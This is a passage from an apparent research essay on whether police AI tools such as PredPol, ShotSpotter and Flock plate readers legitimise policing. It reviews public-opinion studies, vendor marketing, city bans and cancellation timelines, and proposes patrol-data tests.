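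*Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, by Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, reports a larger American survey of 4,198 people in late 2021 and early 2022, which found lukewarm support for police use of an AI tool. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 2.84 when the local sheriff would use the tool and 2.76 when the FBI would. Trust that the agency would use it responsibly was 0.27 points higher for the sheriff than for the FBI.

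Support didn't clearly differ overall between tools that predicted crime and tools that looked for misconduct by officers. A department might therefore gain little public credit for choosing a tool to hold its own staff to account. Support also didn't fall when people read that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. This helps the critics' case, because it suggests police may lose little public support by buying something they can't use properly. But Schiff and colleagues had no version without AI, so they can't say whether the tool made policing more or less popular.

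The result closest to ethics-washing comes from two Dutch experiments on police software that gives recommendations to users of an online service. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that any kind of explanation increased trust in the recommendations. They suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, regardless of the explanation's content. If so, a police force could gain trust with an explanation that tells people almost nothing. But the experiments tested online recommendations, and the finding may not apply to decisions about whom to search.

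Opinion polls are less useful than experiments for testing the first prediction. In CENTRIC's *AI+Policing National Citizen Consultation* (2025), an online survey of 10,114 people in the UK, 61.3% supported police use of AI. People who already trust the police may be readier to let them use new technology, so this result doesn't show that AI increased trust. Henning, Carmony and Peterson found in *Public Support for Gunshot Detection Technology* (2024) that people who trusted their local police more were more likely to support microphones that detect gunfire.

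Greater acceptance isn't always a sign of ethics-washing, either. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Susan Miller and Lael Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that Black people were under-represented in the local force. According to Streetsblog NYC's *Support For Camera Enforcement Increases When Put in Racial Justice Context*, Americans were also more willing to accept traffic cameras after researchers reminded them of the dangers that police stops pose to people of colour. If cameras replaced those stops, as Salib proposes, people would be accepting a real change.

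### How people in Chicago used evidence of bias

Ziosi and Pruss (2024) interviewed 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, for *Evidence of What, for Whom?*: seven from community organisations, six researchers and five from the public sector, including two police officers. The interviewees' responses to a tool's bias went well beyond how to fix it, whereas discussion should stay focused on fixes if tools weaken demands for larger change.

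The interviews were about a model for forecasting where and when crime would happen, which University of Chicago researchers had published in 2022. No police force had deployed it. Its developers also compared crime with arrests and found that when crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests rose too, but in poorer areas arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. They thought that police with limited resources were prioritising wealthy neighbourhoods, and recommended allocating patrols according to need.

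The interviewees used this evidence of bias in six ways.

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Reform | Some researchers and officers wanted police to distribute patrols better |
| Reaffirm | An officer said police were in Black and Latino areas because the data sent them there |
| Reject | The leader of a group for people returning from prison wanted police to use no such tools |
| Reveal | A research group published its own data on police misconduct |
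| Reframe | Community workers traced crime to poverty, segregation and racism |
| Repair | An organiser asked how the information could help to build healthy communities |

Part of the disagreement was over what "overpoliced" means. The developers' paper implied that wealthy areas had more police because those areas had more resources, which made a heavy police presence sound like a privilege. Most of the community organisations and public officials used the word for poor areas, and many of the organisations meant it as a complaint.

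One officer came close to describing ethics-washing as a plan, saying that AI could help the police with their "marketing ability to brand us as open as transparent and as accountable", and calling transparency and accountability "buzzwords" of the period after George Floyd's murder. At least one potential user therefore saw the tool as good publicity, but the remark doesn't show that the department shared the idea or that the public would have believed the marketing. The other officer feared that such technology would keep police at their desks, when their job was a social one. One of the model's developers didn't want police to use it directly to allocate patrols.

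The study counts somewhat against the third prediction, because people who wanted larger change used evidence of the tool's bias to support their case. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2024 project by Haque and colleagues, who brought residents, technical experts and police together to discuss a crime-mapping application. The residents were more likely than the experts to question why anyone wanted the tool.

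These are small groups, and many of the people Ziosi and Pruss interviewed already worked for change. Only eight of the 18 had direct experience or knowledge of the model. The researchers also openly oppose tools of this kind. Their interviews are good evidence of the range of arguments, but not of how common each is.

They also report a community worker's view that older Black residents ask for more police because "it's the only tool they know". That may be true of some residents, but others may know about the alternatives and still want more police because they fear being shot. Chalfin and colleagues found that extra officers do prevent some homicides.

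### Selling police technology after 2020

After George Floyd's murder in May 2020, companies had to sell police technology to a more suspicious public. PredPol presented its software as restrained. Route Fifty's *Santa Cruz bans predictive policing* (2020) repeated PredPol's claim that its software needed "just three data points" about crimes. The company later rebranded as Geolitica.

SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, dismissed its critics as a "tiny minority" in *Majority of Americans Support Acoustic Gunshot Detection* and cited a September 2021 poll of 2,200 adults, 66% of whom backed the technology. Independent research has found less support. Henning and colleagues found respondents evenly divided, and those who had already heard of gunshot detection were more likely to oppose it. In a YouGov poll, voters overwhelmingly preferred to wait for independent proof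 that such a tool worked.

SoundThinking has also used polls in Chicago. Its *What Chicago Voters Think About Gunshot Detection, and Why We Asked* concludes from the company's own survey that voters want the technology to "stay part of the mix". ShotSpotter paid a polling firm for another survey of Chicago residents, and the National Policing Institute, a non-profit research group, reviewed the design. The company evidently wanted to demonstrate public support, but the polls don't show that gunshot detection made the police more popular.

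Flock, which makes number-plate readers, responded to a backlash in August 2026 with new safeguards. Some officers had used plate readers to track their former partners. According to City Journal's *Police Tech's PR Problem* (2026), Flock now requires every department to use a system that flags suspicious searches, and officers to enter a case code before they search. It also cut the default period for keeping data to seven days, although departments can change this.

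Two of these safeguards address the abuse directly, but the third, the seven-day limit on keeping data, is less convincing. City Journal cites Andrew Wheeler, a data scientist who has worked with police departments. He points out that deleting old data may hamper a long murder investigation but won't stop an officer from repeatedly looking up an ex-partner. Wheeler would keep the data for longer and require a warrant to search past records. A warrant requirement would do more to stop a stalker than a seven-day limit, though the limit is easy to advertise.

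City Journal, which favours the technology, says that strong safeguards are "what allows police to have technology at all". Critics of surveillance bureaucracy observe almost the same thing and object to it. Whether Flock's safeguards are ethics-washing depends on whether they reduce the abuse. The company could help settle this by publishing how many searches its system flags, how many officers it locks out and how departments respond.

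Much less is known about whether these tools help protect police budgets. Ziosi and Pruss cite research arguing that departments used public demands for accountability to justify body cameras and bigger budgets. But police budgets can survive for other reasons, such as rising homicides and falling support for defunding the police in 2020 and 2021. To test whether the tools helped, researchers could take cities with similar crime, politics and finances in 2019 and compare later police spending in those with and without predictive software. They would also need to read council debates to see whether anyone used the software as an argument for police funding.

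### Cities that dropped the tools

Events in Los Angeles give little support to the idea that a prediction tool protects a police budget. When the Police Commission discussed its 2019 audit, Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department couldn't "push the pause button" on location-based prediction. Courthouse News reports that Police Chief Michel Moore replied that losing PredPol would put officers at a disadvantage. About a year later, Moore ended its use with immediate effect.

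In a memo of 15 April 2020, Chief Moore attributed the decision to drop PredPol to the financial effects of the pandemic, not to activists' concerns, according to BuzzFeed News. He said the software would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars that could go to "more central activities", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). Campaigners credited their own protests. Both sides may be partly right, because years of criticism could have made PredPol easy to cut. The protests that followed Floyd's murder can't explain the decision, which came about six weeks before it.

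Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing, but its police had already stopped using it. They began a pilot in 2011, and Andy Mills suspended the practice when he became chief in 2017, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020). The city council voted 7–0 for the ban on 23 June 2020. A press release from the campaign group Oakland Privacy, *First Municipal Ban on Predictive Policing in Santa Cruz*, says the mayor proposed the ban after taking part in a panel on surveillance. KQED reports that Mills fully supported it.

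Santa Cruz police had abandoned the software three years before the ban, so the ban could prevent its return but couldn't change that summer's patrols. It was also an easy way for the council to show that it was acting, so a ban can itself be a kind of ethics-washing. But Good Times' *Was It Racist?* reports that the council also set up two groups that afternoon to review police policy, and that Mills announced changes to his department's rules.

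NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out* lists other cities that followed, including New Orleans, which acted in December 2020, and Oakland, where the council voted unanimously for a ban in January 2021. Oakland's law also requires police to get permission before they acquire other surveillance technology, according to EFF, a digital rights group. This makes it harder for them to replace a banned product with a similar one under another name.

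The fourth prediction, that tools outlive proof of failure, can be checked roughly by comparing dates.

| Tool | Evaluation or audit that raised doubts | End of use |
|---|---|---|
| Operation LASER, Los Angeles | March 2019 | April 2019 |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | March 2019 | April 2020 |
| Strategic Subject List, Chicago | 2016 | 2019 |
| ShotSpotter, Chicago | 2021 | City announced an end by September 2024 |

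In Chicago, both tools lasted about three years after researchers or investigators found serious problems. Ziosi and Pruss note that investigations linked ShotSpotter to inaccurate alerts and unconstitutional stops. LASER ended within weeks of its audit, although it was already winding down. These cases suggest that bad results can get a tool cancelled, but often slowly. They don't show how often this happens, because they leave out tools that police kept despite bad results.

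### What would show whether policing changed

Researchers have measured only part of the claim that tools legitimise policing. Experiments show how people react to a description of a tool, usually within minutes of reading it. Cancellation dates roughly show how long discredited tools stay in use. The claims about budgets and weaker demands for change rest mostly on historical interpretation, such as Rahman's account of police reform since the 1920s. This history is good reason to suspect that police will use data tools in the same way, but it can't show how large the effect is.

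The cancellations have two competing explanations. One is that software made biased policing easier to attack, because an officer's hunch leaves few records, while PredPol had a contract, a price and maps that journalists could compare with census data. The other is that police dropped the software but continued the practice. Los Angeles gives some support to both, because campaigners helped make its tools notorious, but police there still choose small areas for extra attention.

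Patrol records would help decide between them. Researchers could run a copy of the old algorithm on crime data from before, during and after its use to find the boxes it would have chosen in each period. They could then use location data from police cars to calculate how much patrol time those boxes received. The table gives three possible results, with invented figures.

| Share of patrol time in the algorithm's boxes: before adoption | During use | After cancellation | Likely explanation |
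|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5% | The tool changed patrols, and cancelling it reversed the change |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | The product went, but the patrols stayed |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | The tool never had much effect on patrols |

Without figures from before adoption, the second and third results would look the same, although only the second would show that police had kept a practice the software introduced. The third is a real possibility, since police in Plainfield seem to have ignored nearly all of PredPol's predictions.

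In Santa Cruz, researchers should compare patrols before and after 2017, when police stopped using the software, because the 2020 ban came too late to affect patrols. Los Angeles is harder to study because the pandemic changed both crime and police work in the same spring that the city's police stopped using PredPol. Comparing Los Angeles with cities that kept their software through the pandemic would help separate the effects of the pandemic from those of dropping PredPol.

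Researchers would also need records of stops, searches and minor arrests. After a tool was withdrawn, officers could spend as much time in the same streets but stop far fewer people. That would be an improvement for residents, but patrol records alone would not show it.
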